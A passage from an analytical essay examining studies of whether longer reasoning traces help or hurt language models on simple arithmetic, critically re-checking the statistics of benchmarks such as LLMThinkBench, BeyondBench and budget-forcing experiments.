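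Even for open models, a label describes the kind of text that dominates a trace and doesn't measure what that text achieved. Phi-4-reasoning's trace for sorting a list was labelled "useful" and took 312 tokens, but Phi-4 sorted the same list correctly in 89. A trace labelled redundant may also contain several hundred tokens of necessary working before the repetition starts. The shares therefore don't estimate how many tokens a model could save.

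Some long traces end in wrong answers. Phi-4-reasoning made an arithmetic error in a multiplication that took 3,214 tokens, and it went wrong while checking a mean, giving an incorrect answer after 2,891 tokens. Srivastava and colleagues report that computational errors account for 47% of reasoning models' mistakes, and that standard models make fewer of them. However, the 47% is a share of mistakes, and the nine reasoning models got about 26 of every hundred answers wrong, so about 12 in every hundred had computational errors. The 30 standard models got 43 in every hundred wrong. Format errors made up 31% of those, which leaves up to 30 in every hundred that could be computational.

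### High scores on word problems, lower scores on sums

Srivastava and colleagues suspect that memorised shortcuts explain why some Qwen2.5 models score much higher on GSM8K than on LLMThinkBench. GSM8K was released in 2021, so its problems could have been included in training data since then. A model trained on them could score well without doing arithmetic reliably.

The gap could also arise without any memorisation. If a model performs each operation correctly with probability p, and one mistake spoils the answer, its chance of getting n operations right is

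P(correct) = pⁿ

If a model gets each step right 99.5% of the time, it will get a word problem with four operations right 98% of the time. Adding 64 numbers takes 63 additions, so it will get that sum right only 73% of the time. The same reliability per step therefore produces a high score on GSM8K and a much lower one on long lists.

Averaging over 14 different tasks can also hide large differences between them. A model that scored 95% on 11 tasks and zero on the other three would average just under 75%. Products of eight numbers are very hard to compute without a calculator, and the mode task has problems with its definition and marking. A model with a low average could therefore still be near-perfect at adding short lists. Results for each task and list length would show how much of the low average this explains.

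In BeyondBench, Srivastava and colleagues make the stronger claim that models scoring over 90% on tests such as GSM8K reach only about 50% on "equivalent" newly generated tasks. But the accompanying chart uses the hard part of BeyondBench, which has problems such as Sudoku and placing queens on a chessboard. These are not equivalent to grade-school word problems, so the drop doesn't measure how much of GSM8K a model has memorised.

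"Memorised" can also mean recalling either the answer to a particular problem, such as 72, or a general method, such as column addition. Only the method helps with new numbers, and BeyondBench explicitly counts learning a general method as genuine algorithmic learning. Newly generated problems guard against the recall of answers, at least on long lists, but they cannot show whether a model computes or applies a familiar pattern. Srivastava and colleagues list this as an open question among the limitations of LLMThinkBench. A more direct test would extract the calculations from GSM8K problems and pose them as plain arithmetic with new numbers of the same size.

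### Newer models

LLMThinkBench appeared in the proceedings of a July 2026 conference, but GPT-5, the newest model in it, dates from August 2025. OpenAI's models from that year already look quite different from the Phi-4 and Qwen pairs. BeyondBench gives these results for its easy tasks, with the GPT-5 models at maximum reasoning effort:

| GPT-4.1 model (April 2025) | GPT-5 model (August 2025) | Accuracy | Average tokens | Token ratio |
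|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | 92.2% → 97.3% | 409 → 992 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | 93.3% → 96.1% | 916 → 799 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano | 80.5% → 96.1% | 1,161 → 1,377 | 1.2 |

All three reasoning models were more accurate, and GPT-5-mini used fewer tokens than its predecessor. LLMThinkBench's main results list lower token counts for GPT-4.1, which would make the ratios 2.9, 2.4 and 4.1, still far below the 11 to 16 of the open pairs.

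Hidden tokens are unlikely to be the whole explanation. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model from August 2025 whose trace is visible, scored 93.3% with 822 tokens. It scored higher than any Qwen3 model and used less than a third as many tokens as Qwen3-32B. Nous Research also found OpenAI's models the most token-efficient on mathematics. The length of traces on simple sums therefore depends partly on the model family.

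The OpenAI pairs isolate the effect of reasoning no better than the Qwen pairs do, because a new generation changes many things at once. *The Reasoning Tax* makes this point about closed models in general and recommends comparing the same model with reasoning switched on and off. Such switches and effort settings have largely replaced separate reasoning models. According to *Exstill*, the strongest open models of 2026 reason by default, and Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 do so at their highest effort setting.

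Independent tests from 2026 that switch a model's reasoning on and off have produced mixed results, and few of them involve arithmetic. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, solved 87.0% of GSM8K using an average of 147 tokens. That average would probably be higher without the 256-token cap, which 11.5% of responses reached. With reasoning on, the same model averaged 3,028 tokens on LLMThinkBench's sums.

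In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests how well models manipulate the characters in a text, reasoning lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.6-27B from 89.9% to 81.9% when the prompt included one worked example. It made little difference to the accuracy of Gemma4-31B. According to the paper, these tasks were already easy for the models, so reasoning mostly gave them more chances to garble the answer.

Counting entries in a long list gave the opposite result. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) asked models how many records belonged to a given category, a task much like LLMThinkBench's counts of odd and even numbers. With reasoning on, accuracy rose from 32.3% to 96.0% for a Qwen model and from 30.3% to 61.7% for a Gemma model, on 300 problems each. The two modes also had different instructions and output length limits, so even this comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

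## What happens to accuracy when the same model reasons more or less

Even matched pairs of models usually differ in more than how much they reason. A better experiment keeps the model and the problems the same and changes only how much the model reasons. Researchers have done this by changing the effort setting, switching reasoning off, capping the output, asking for short answers, and making the model continue past the point where it would have stopped. Each method has side effects that can also change accuracy.

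### Why wrong answers tend to be longer

Kaiser and colleagues compared the length of right and wrong answers within each of 25 models on the CogniLoad logic puzzles, leaving out responses that hit the token limit. Wrong answers were on average 1.23 times as long as right ones. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.86, averaging 6,370 tokens for right answers and 11,856 for wrong ones.

Differences in difficulty could produce such a gap even if length caused no errors. Suppose a model uses 500 tokens on each problem in half of a test and gets 98% of them right, then uses 2,000 tokens on each problem in the other half and gets 70% right. Within each half, right and wrong answers are the same length. Over the whole test, right answers average 1,125 tokens and wrong ones average 1,906, or 1.69 times as many.

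The differences between models fit this explanation. CogniLoad puzzles have between 20 and 250 statements. GPT-5 solved 92% of them, so its few failures were probably concentrated among the hardest. Phi-4-mini-reasoning solved only 26%, so it must have failed on many kinds of puzzles. Its right and wrong answers both averaged 7,969 tokens.

Comparing several responses to the same problem controls for difficulty but leaves another confound. An early mistake can make the final answer wrong and also lengthen the trace, because the model gets inconsistent results and keeps trying to fix them. Experimenters have to vary length deliberately to find out whether length itself affects accuracy.

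### Effort settings

Srivastava and colleagues ran OpenAI's 2025 reasoning models on LLMThinkBench at each effort setting. The o-series models had no "minimal" setting in the experiment.

| Model | Minimal | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84% | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| GPT-5-mini | 90% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| GPT-5-nano | 52% | 93% | 94% | 96% |
| o3 | – | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| o4-mini | – | 95% | 95% | 95% |
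| o3-mini | – | 93% | 93% | 93% |

By far the largest gains came between minimal and low effort. GPT-5-nano went from 48 errors per hundred problems to 7. At minimal effort, 98% of its responses were in the required format, so missing answers can't explain its low score. Those responses averaged only 66 visible tokens, compared with 158 for GPT-5 and 180 for GPT-5-mini, so GPT-5-nano probably answered many of the problems with hardly any working.

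In their abstract, Srivastava and colleagues write that the GPT-5 and o-series models show "zero accuracy gain" from low to high effort. That is true of the o-series, at least to the nearest point, but GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano each gained three points. Whether such a gain could be chance depends on the standard error of the difference between two scores:

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and n is the number of problems, which is 1,400 if each model answered 100 per task. For GPT-5-nano, the standard error is 0.86 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 1.7 points. The margin for GPT-5-mini is about 1.5 points. Because the published scores are rounded, either model's gain could be as small as two points, which would still exceed its margin. GPT-5's gain of one point is within its margin of 1.4 points and may be noise.

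The paper lists much larger spreads, from 15 to 40 points, beside the GPT-5 family's scores. These presumably describe how much accuracy varied between kinds of problem, since the uncertainty in an average over 1,400 problems would be far smaller.

GPT-5-mini gained three points in accuracy from low to high effort, which means it made half as many errors. The published token counts seem to leave out hidden reasoning, so they can't show how many more tokens the improvement took.

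Google's Gemini models take a reasoning budget in tokens instead of an effort level. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 92% with reasoning disabled, 93% with a budget of 4,915 tokens and 92% with 24,576. With reasoning disabled, the model still wrote an average of 389 visible tokens, which leaves room for a good deal of working, so the similar scores don't show that reasoning is useless on these tasks. Raising the budget may also not have made the model reason more. If the budget acts as an upper limit and most of the problems need only a few hundred tokens, limits of 4,915 and 24,576 would have the same effect on those problems.

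Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 90% with a budget of 128 tokens, 71% with 12,979 and 89% with 19,405. Srivastava and colleagues suggest the dip may be a threshold effect in how the model allocates its budget. Missing answers are a more likely cause, because the share of responses in the required format also fell, from 87% to 74%, and then recovered.

They summarise the effect of a reasoning budget, b, in a formula:

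A(b) = A_max · (1 − e^(−b/τ)) + ε(b)

A_max is the highest accuracy the model can reach, τ is about 1,000 tokens, and ε(b) represents errors that accumulate in long traces. The formula does not fit the Gemini results. At 128 tokens, the main term gives only 12% of the maximum accuracy, but Gemini-2.5-Pro was as accurate with that budget as with any other. With no reasoning, the main term is zero, but Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 92%. The error term would have to supply nearly all the accuracy, so these results do not suggest that the benefit of reasoning levels off on a scale of 1,000 tokens.

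### Switching reasoning on and off

*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues, 2025) tested eight Qwen3 models with reasoning off and on, using word problems from GSM8K and ASDIV. ASDIV sorts its problems by school grade.

| Parameters | ASDIV grade 1 | ASDIV grade 5 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 87.7% → 97.4% | 55.5% → 82.2% | 50.8% → 74.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 94.9% → 99.5% | 68.5% → 88.4% | 65.3% → 87.0% |
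| 4 billion | 99.5% → 100% | 77.4% → 90.4% | 76.0% → 91.8% |
| 8 billion | 97.4% → 99.0% | 76.0% → 90.4% | 80.0% → 92.0% |
| 14 billion | 96.9% → 98.5% | 73.3% → 90.4% | 74.3% → 93.5% |
| 30 billion | 97.9% → 99.0% | 75.3% → 89.7% | 79.5% → 94.0% |
| 32 billion | 94.9% → 100% | 68.5% → 87.0% | 65.3% → 92.3% |
| 235 billion | 97.4% → 100% | 76.0% → 90.4% | 74.8% → 91.5% |

They conclude that reasoning helps mainly in models with fewer than 4 to 8 billion parameters, and that above this size the gain mostly approaches zero. This fits the grade 1 results fairly well. The smallest model gained almost ten points, while most of the larger ones gained between half a point and three, and half a point is only one of the 195 problems. The 32-billion-parameter model is an exception, because reasoning corrected all ten of its errors.

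The threshold disappears on harder word problems. On GSM8K, every model gained at least 12 points, and the 32-billion-parameter model gained more than the smallest one. Zhang and colleagues count a question as simple if a bright middle-school student could solve it, and they describe GSM8K in the same terms. So by their definition, reasoning can help large models a great deal on simple problems.

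Some of the gain on GSM8K may come from a prompt or marking method that lowered scores when reasoning was off. Qwen3-8B scored 80.0% in that mode, but *The Coupling Tax* reports 87.0% for the same model and mode, even with a much tighter limit on output. Oddly, the 32-billion-parameter model also did no better than the one with 1.7 billion.

The number of extra words needed for each additional correct answer depends heavily on the difficulty of the problems. On grade 1 problems, Qwen3-8B's average response grew from 43 words to 338 and the model got three more answers right, which is about 19,000 extra words per additional correct answer. On GSM8K, the figure was about 5,800.

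Zhang and colleagues estimate that 80% of the largest model's extra computation on GSM8K brought no measurable gain. The main reason is that the model already solved three quarters of the problems without reasoning. Saving that computation would require knowing in advance which problems the model could solve without reasoning.

The difference was much larger on date arithmetic. On questions such as finding the date 3,674 days after 26 February 1068, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 8.4% with reasoning off and 88.1% with it on. Counting that many days involves a long series of easy steps, including adjusting for leap years.

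They mainly discuss the largest model, which improved only from 32.2% to 52.5%. They attribute this to a ceiling on what the model can represent, beyond which more reasoning does not help. But five smaller models scored between 59.7% and 89.6% on the same questions with reasoning on, so such a ceiling would be surprising in a model with 235 billion parameters. Its traces averaged about 2,300 words, while the others' averaged more than 3,100. It may have stopped too soon, though this again compares different models.

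### Cutting off the output

When Srivastava and colleagues capped responses at 1,024 tokens, the accuracy of every reasoning model they tested fell sharply:

| Model | Accuracy | Responses in required format | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 82.1% → 28.4% | 91.6% → 42.3% | 3,028 → 791 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.1% → 30.2% | 93.1% → 44.6% | 2,846 → 779 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 70.2% → 40.5% | 89.6% → 59.3% | 3,172 → 910 |
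| Phi-4-reasoning | 72.2% → 53.5% | 96.2% → 90.2% | 6,066 → 1,014 |

Much of the fall comes from responses that ended before the model gave an answer. Without the cap, Qwen3-8B gave 82.1 correct answers for every 91.6 responses in the required format, or about 90%. At the same ratio, the capped model would have scored 0.90 × 42.3%, or about 38%. Unfinished responses would therefore explain about 44 of the 54 points lost, or roughly four fifths. This estimate is approximate because the parser can also find answers outside the required format.

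Srivastava and colleagues interpret the collapse as a sign that the models can't adapt their reasoning to a limit, but the experiment probably doesn't test this. They list the limit among the generation settings, along with temperature, and the prompts they publish don't mention it. The models most likely had no information about the limit, so they couldn't have shortened their working to fit it.

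They also contrast the collapse with the relative stability of models that don't write long traces, but the same cap is much less severe for those models. The 1,024-token cap is nearly three times Phi-4's average response but a sixth of Phi-4-reasoning's. To restrict Phi-4 as much relative to its average response, the cap would have to be about 64 tokens.

With a 1,024-token cap, Phi-4-reasoning's responses averaged 1,014 tokens, so nearly all of them must have reached the limit. Yet 90% contained an answer in the required format, and more than half were marked correct. Many responses therefore seem to have included the right answer before the cap and then continued. Some of these may be lucky matches, since the parser can take a number from unfinished working. Even so, a cap reduces accuracy less for a model that writes down an answer early and then checks it than for one that leaves the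 answer until the end.

### Telling the model to be brief

ThoughtTerminator, the method that Pu and colleagues propose, sets a deadline but keeps the model informed of it. It needs no retraining and works in three stages:

1. Another language model estimates the difficulty of the question. In the trained version, this is a small Llama model that assigns one of ten difficulty levels, and the deadline is the average length of the shortest correct answers at that level.
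2. As the reasoning model writes, the program inserts messages stating how many tokens it has used and how many remain. They come every 250 tokens, or halfway to the deadline if that is sooner. If the program finds a final answer at one of these points, it stops the model.
3. At the deadline, the program inserts a last message and restricts the model's next tokens to the format of a final answer.

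The model therefore always gives an answer, which removes the main problem with a plain cap. The five reasoning models improved by between 76% and 91% on the global overthinking score. Accuracy rose from 50% to 80% for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 73% to 81% for a 7-billion-parameter model. It fell from 94% to 80% for QwQ-32B, from 92% to 80% for an 8-billion-parameter model, and by one percentage point for QwQ-32B-Preview.

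Pu and colleagues write that their method increases accuracy. The average rose by about two points, but only because of gains in the two weakest models. Forcing an answer may have helped in traces where those models would otherwise have kept repeating the same reasoning. The two strongest models used fewer tokens but lost 12 to 14 points of accuracy.

On the easy mathematics questions in DUMB500, all the models overthought less, and their results were about equal or better. However, this comparison uses Pass@10, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of ten attempts. If the chance of success on each attempt fell from 95% to 70%, Pass@10 would still be over 99.99%, so it could easily miss a loss of accuracy that would matter to someone who asks once.

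A much simpler method is to ask for a short answer. Srivastava and colleagues compared their standard prompt with a concise one and an ultra-concise one. The concise prompt asks for only the final answer, and the ultra-concise prompt also tells the model to use as few tokens as possible.

| Model | Standard | Concise | Ultra-concise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 72.2%, 6,066 tokens | 70.9%, 3,457 | 68.3%, 2,235 |
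| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 70.2%, 3,172 tokens | 68.9%, 2,145 | 66.8%, 1,523 |
| o3-mini | 93.0%, 340 tokens | 91.8%, 267 | 89.9%, 195 |
| Phi-4 | 78.9%, 379 tokens | 78.2%, 287 | 77.5%, 235 |

With the ultra-concise prompt, Phi-4-reasoning used 63% fewer tokens and lost 3.9 points of accuracy. This is a much better tradeoff than the cap, which lowered accuracy by almost 19 points. The concise prompt saved about 189,000 tokens per correct answer lost, while going from concise to ultra-concise saved only about 49,000 per correct answer lost. Some of the omitted text was useful, since accuracy fell, but most of it evidently made little difference.

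Phi-4-reasoning's accuracy fell with each prompt that shortened its traces. These results also count against the claim that long traces make it less accurate than Phi-4, because shorter traces should then have brought its accuracy closer to Phi-4's 78.9%. The prompts may have changed more than length, for example by discouraging useful steps along with redundant checks. Still, the results don't suggest that Phi-4-reasoning would do better on these tasks if it simply wrote less.

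Even when the prompt asked for no explanation, Phi-4-reasoning wrote almost ten times as much as Phi-4. A prompt can reduce verbosity learned in training, but it came nowhere near removing it in this model. The counts for o3-mini probably include only visible text, so the prompt may have shortened the answer without shortening the hidden reasoning much.

### Making the model continue

*When More Thinking Hurts* tests the other extreme with a technique called budget forcing. If the model is about to stop before it has used its budget, the experimenters add the word "Wait" and let it continue. When the budget runs out, they end the trace and make the model answer. They repeat this for budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens in steps of 500.

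On MATH-500, the best token budget for the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model rose with difficulty, from about 1,000 for the easiest of the five levels to 7,500 for the hardest. The trend is plausible, but the exact figures are less certain because each is the best of 32 budgets, tested on only about 100 problems per level on average. On the easiest level, accuracy was already close to its maximum at small budgets, so a few lucky answers could decide which budget looks best.

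The evidence that accuracy falls after its peak is weaker than the paper suggests. On 60 problems from the AIME competition, accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. Each problem is worth 1.67 percentage points, so the drop is about half a problem. It is also unclear how the percentages were calculated, because with one answer per problem at each budget, 55.8% would mean 33.5 correct answers, which is impossible.

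The paper's counts of changed answers are inconsistent with its accuracy figures. From 12,000 tokens onwards, it lists 24 changes from wrong to right and 79 from right to wrong. That would mean a net loss of 55 correct answers out of 60, but accuracy fell by less than one point. The paper's figures for graduate-level science questions deserve similar caution because they use the same method. The 2.5-point drop from the peak on that test is about five questions out of 198.

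In some cases, further reasoning does turn a right answer into a wrong one. The researchers read 80 traces where this happened, and in 54 of them the model explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it. In one counting problem, the model had the correct answer of 220 at 4,000 tokens, then began to suspect that it had counted some cases twice and changed the answer to 198.

Adding "Wait" could itself cause such doubts, since it suggests that something is wrong. To check this, the paper looks at 312 responses in which the model wrote more than 8,000 tokens without being forced. Accuracy was 52.1% for unforced traces of 8,000 to 10,000 tokens and 47.3% for those of 12,000 to 16,000, close to the 52.4% and 48.2% for forced traces. The paper concludes that overthinking is not an artifact of adding "Wait".

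But with natural traces, problem difficulty can again distort the comparison. A model that chooses to write 14,000 tokens is probably working on a harder problem than when it chooses to write 9,000, so its accuracy would be lower even if the extra reasoning did no harm. The similar figures for forced traces don't establish that the extra reasoning lowers accuracy, because they conflict with the main AIME results, where accuracy was still rising between 8,000 and 12,000 tokens.

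The closest evidence for plain arithmetic is the experiment with effort settings, in which none of the six OpenAI models scored lower at high effort than at low. But those models could still end their reasoning on their own. A test of budget forcing on LLMThinkBench's problems would show whether making a model reason well past the point where it would normally stop leads it to abandon a correct answer.

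## Which arithmetic needs written working

A model can do only a limited amount of computation per token, so it may need a long trace to write down carries and partial products. Cutting that trace would then remove part of the calculation, even if the trace looks wasteful.

The argument is sound in principle, but the number of tokens it can justify depends on how many intermediate results a calculation has and how many of those a model can work out without writing them down.

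### One multiplication on paper

To multiply 4,736 by 5,829, the school method takes the digits of the second number one at a time:

- 4,736 × 9 = 42,624
- 4,736 × 20 = 94,720
- 4,736 × 800 = 3,788,800
- 4,736 × 5,000 = 23,680,000

Adding these gives running totals of 137,344 and 3,926,144, and then the answer, 27,606,144.

The four lines omit 16 single-digit multiplications and 11 carries. With the four partial products and two running totals, there are 33 intermediate results, not counting the carries in the final additions. Adding the same two numbers takes four column sums and at most three carries between columns, each 0 or 1.

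A formula from Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, shows where the difference comes from. If the digits of x, from right to left, are k₀, k₁, k₂ and so on, and those of y are l₀, l₁, l₂ and so on, then

x · y = Σ_t ( Σ_{i+j=t} k_i · l_j ) · 10^t

The inner sum adds the products of all the digit pairs that contribute to column t. In the example, the products in the thousands column are 6 × 5, 3 × 8, 7 × 2 and 4 × 9, which add up to 104, plus 12 carried from the right. When two numbers are added, each column has only two digits, however long the numbers are.

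Writing out the four partial products and three additions takes about 130 tokens in a model that splits numbers into single digits. Spelling out all 16 digit-by-digit products might bring the total to 300. The scratch-paper argument can therefore justify a few hundred tokens for this problem, or perhaps twice that with a full check, but not several thousand.

### Long numbers

Kreitner and colleagues tested eight leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, on nine numerical tasks. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits and ranged from tiny fractions to almost 10¹⁵, so most of the problems were harder than elementary arithmetic. The researchers told the models not to use a calculator, but they couldn't check whether the closed models complied, so they treat those models' scores as upper limits.

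They counted exact answers and also scored how close each answer came. With ŷ for the model's answer and y for the correct one, the calculation is:

Relative error = |ŷ − y| / (|ŷ| + |y|)

Score = min(1, −log₁₀(relative error) / 15)

A tiny added constant, omitted here, keeps the logarithm defined when the answer is exact. The score is roughly the number of digits the model gets right before its first mistake, divided by 15, so 0.2 means three correct digits. An exact answer scores 1, and an answer with the wrong sign scores 0. Short answers lose more for a single error. If a model gave 27,606,244 for the multiplication above, it would get seven of the eight digits right but score only 0.38.

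Nearly all the models were almost perfect at sorting and at finding the smallest or largest number. They also did very well on addition and on calculating means, whether or not they reasoned at length. On multiplication, division, powers and standard deviations, no model with reasoning switched off scored above 60%. An average score of 60% could come from nine correct digits in every answer, or from a mixture of exact answers and answers that were far off. Reasoning improved results on these tasks but used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per calculation.

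Some of that length is justifiable. Multiplying two 15-digit numbers digit by digit takes 225 products, so 5,000 tokens would allow only about 22 for each. 30,000 tokens would allow about 133, which is much harder to justify as space for storing intermediate results. Most of the numbers in the test were probably shorter than 15 digits and would have needed fewer products.

Whether a model needs written working also depends on how it takes in numbers. Kreitner and colleagues trained small language models on an encoding called BitTokens, which turns any number into one token built from its binary sign, exponent and digits. These models learned to do basic arithmetic almost perfectly without a chain of reasoning. The limits of today's large models therefore come partly from their tokenizers and training.

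### Answers with no visible working

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested how much multiplication a model can do before it writes anything. They gave 13 models the same 1,000 four-digit multiplications and told them to answer immediately. Each prompt included ten examples that showed only the question and the answer. Where the provider allowed it, the researchers also began the response with "Answer:", which left the model no room for working.

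They report that most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications this way, and that leading models cannot solve five-digit ones. Four-digit problems fall in between. In a second condition, the researchers inserted the numbers from 1 to 100 between the question and the answer. These roughly 200 filler tokens were the same for every problem, so they carried no information about it. The table also includes a separate test with five to seven nested operations on numbers from −99 to 99.

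| Model | Four-digit multiplication | With filler tokens | Nested operations, no filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3% | 99.2% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.5% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 97.0% | 51.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.0% | 95.1% | 23.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0% | 82.7% | 13.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8% | 81.8% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.6% | 77.9% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.6% | 69.2% | 11.0% |
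| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.7% | 72.8% | 61.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 65.8% | 31.5% |
| GLM-5 | 42.2% | 39.2% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 30.9% | 23.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31.5% | 35.8% | 12.4% |

There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, too many for a model to have seen most of the answers, and an eight-digit product is too long to guess. A score of 70% therefore means that the network usually computes the equivalent of those 33 intermediate results internally. This weakens the scratch-paper argument for problems of this size, but the argument still holds for a user who needs the right answer, because 70% accuracy is too low.

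Digit count alone is a poor guide to which problems need written working. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on the nested operations, although the numbers were much smaller. Qwen3.5-397B fell from 99.3% to 18.9%. One likely reason is that a network can compute the partial products of a multiplication in parallel, whereas each nested operation needs the result of the one inside it. GPT-5's accuracy gain from minimal to low effort on LLMThinkBench fits this explanation, since many of those tasks are also long chains of easy steps.

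Filler tokens raised accuracy on multiplication in nine models, by as much as ten points in Claude Opus 4.5. The four declines are small enough to be chance. In a related test on Claude Opus 4.5, repeating the word "pause" raised accuracy by 8.9 points when placed after the question and by 1.6 when placed before it. This is what one would expect if the model used the extra positions to work on the problem. But in Qwen3-235B, without solved examples, some benefit remained even when the filler positions had no access to the question, so something else must also contribute.

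Filler that tells the reader nothing new may still help the model a little. Baherwani and colleagues note that these gains are small compared with those from real working on the same problems, so they can't be the main justification for long traces.

The table does not reliably rank the models. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 sometimes wrote out their reasoning despite the instructions, and the researchers discarded those responses. Since models write out their reasoning more often on hard problems, the remaining sample may be skewed toward easy ones. Qwen3.5-397B scored 99.3% through a commercial service but 90.6% on the researchers' own machines. The claim about five-digit numbers also deserves some caution, because it would be odd for a model that gets nearly every four-digit product right to fail completely with one more digit.

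### Traces that have to grow

Whether a trace must get longer as a problem gets bigger is partly a mathematical question. In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) study a simplified model of a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. In this model, each new token can draw on a fixed number of bits summarizing the earlier text and a fixed number of earlier tokens, looked up directly.

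Suppose the task is to say whether a list of 20 ones and zeros contains more ones than zeros. The first ten entries can contain 0 to 10 ones, so there are 11 possible counts, but a three-bit summary can distinguish only eight. So at least two counts, say 4 and 5, must have the same summary. If the last ten entries contain six ones, the totals are 10 and 11, and only the second is a majority. The network has the same summary in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong. Looking up a few entries doesn't help if the two lists agree on those entries.

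Written working solves this, because each step only has to update a running count. The price is a longer trace. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that the number of reasoning tokens, T, must grow at least in proportion to the length of the list, n:

T(n) ≥ c · n

Here c is a positive constant and n is large enough. The same must be true of counting the odd numbers in a list and adding up a list, since either result would answer the majority question for a list of ones and zeros. They also cite Bavandpour and colleagues' proof that, in a related model, multiplying numbers and finding medians need a number of steps proportional to the input size. In their own model, finding the largest number needs no extra working, however long the list is.

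On this theory, LLMThinkBench's sum, mean, median and count tasks should need longer traces for 64 numbers than for 8, while its maximum and minimum tasks should not. Results from experiments with GPT-5.2 are mostly consistent with this. On the majority task, the model's accuracy without reasoning fell to chance as the lists grew. With reasoning, it was almost always right, and its token use rose roughly linearly with list length. When it had to find the largest number, token use levelled off, and accuracy stayed near 100% even without reasoning. The exception was finding the last even number in a list, where token use kept rising even though, on this theory, it need not.

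Traces may be longer than necessary even when there is a proof that they must grow. In one task, the model had to decide whether any two numbers in a list add up to a target, ignoring multiples of a fixed number. With 101 numbers, GPT-5.2 did this almost perfectly when the prompt asked for 200 words of working, but not when it asked for 50 or 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on the same task at that size. The models and units differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that much of Gemini's trace was unnecessary.

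The limits also depend on how one idealises the network. Deciding whether a list contains an odd number of ones is easy in Tomlinson and colleagues' model but requires a long trace in Bavandpour and colleagues'. Real transformers match neither model exactly, so the theory is more useful for explaining why some traces grow than for predicting their length.

### Does length follow difficulty?

If traces store intermediate results, harder sums should produce longer traces. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) compared the reasoning of two open OpenAI models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, with the time people take on the same problems. The arithmetic part used 168 problems, half written in digits and half in words, and data from 60 people.

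Problems with three numbers took both people and models longer than problems with two. Two-digit numbers generally took longer than one-digit numbers, and subtraction longer than addition. All 16 comparisons of this kind went in the expected direction at both low and medium effort, and 15 did at high effort. The total of 47 out of 48 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the effort setting barely changed the length of the arithmetic traces, so the three sets of comparisons nearly repeat one another.

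The number of operands and digits is also weak evidence, since a longer problem takes more tokens to restate. Carrying is a better test because a sum such as 47 + 38 has as many digits as 42 + 36 but needs a carry. Carries measurably slowed people down when the problems were written in digits, but not when they were written in words. GPT-OSS-120B showed the same pattern at all three effort settings, while the smaller model didn't. A fixed habit of writing long answers is unlikely to produce that difference.

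Vankov and colleagues had earlier objected that GPT-OSS-120B writes long traces even for 2 + 2, and concluded that trace length reflects a learned template. Hu and Wang reply that length still rises with difficulty, from a low floor. The two observations are compatible if a trace has a fixed part and a variable part:

Tokens = overhead + rate × difficulty

The comparison with people tests whether a model writes more for harder problems. It reveals very little about the overhead, which is the subject of the 2 + 2 objection, because a model could add several hundred unnecessary tokens to every answer and still write more for harder problems.

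Liu and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the overhead. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 115 tokens for one-digit addition, nearly all of which must be overhead, since the sum has one step. It used slightly more, 116 to 153 tokens, for multiplications with one or two digits. For ordinary sums of one to ten digits, all eight models together averaged 2,702 tokens, or about 490 per column of digits.

The same eight models averaged 7,391 tokens on multiplication in base 7, which uses only the digits 0 to 6. This is 2.7 times as many tokens for about seven times as many elementary steps, or roughly 190 tokens per digit product. The true average may be higher because the researchers cut responses off at 10,240 tokens, and the two tasks differ in both operation and number system. Even so, length doesn't appear to rise in proportion to the amount of work, and the easier operation gets more tokens per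 step.

The scratch-paper argument is therefore weakest for addition. Kreitner and colleagues' models could add much longer numbers with little or no reasoning. Some of the models Liu and colleagues tested are much smaller and may need to write more, but 490 tokens is a lot for adding two digits and a carry.

### Why easy puzzles are weak evidence

The best-known evidence that reasoning can hurt on easy problems comes from puzzles. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple compared reasoning models with their standard counterparts on four puzzles of adjustable size, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. On the smallest puzzles, the standard models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both failed on large ones.

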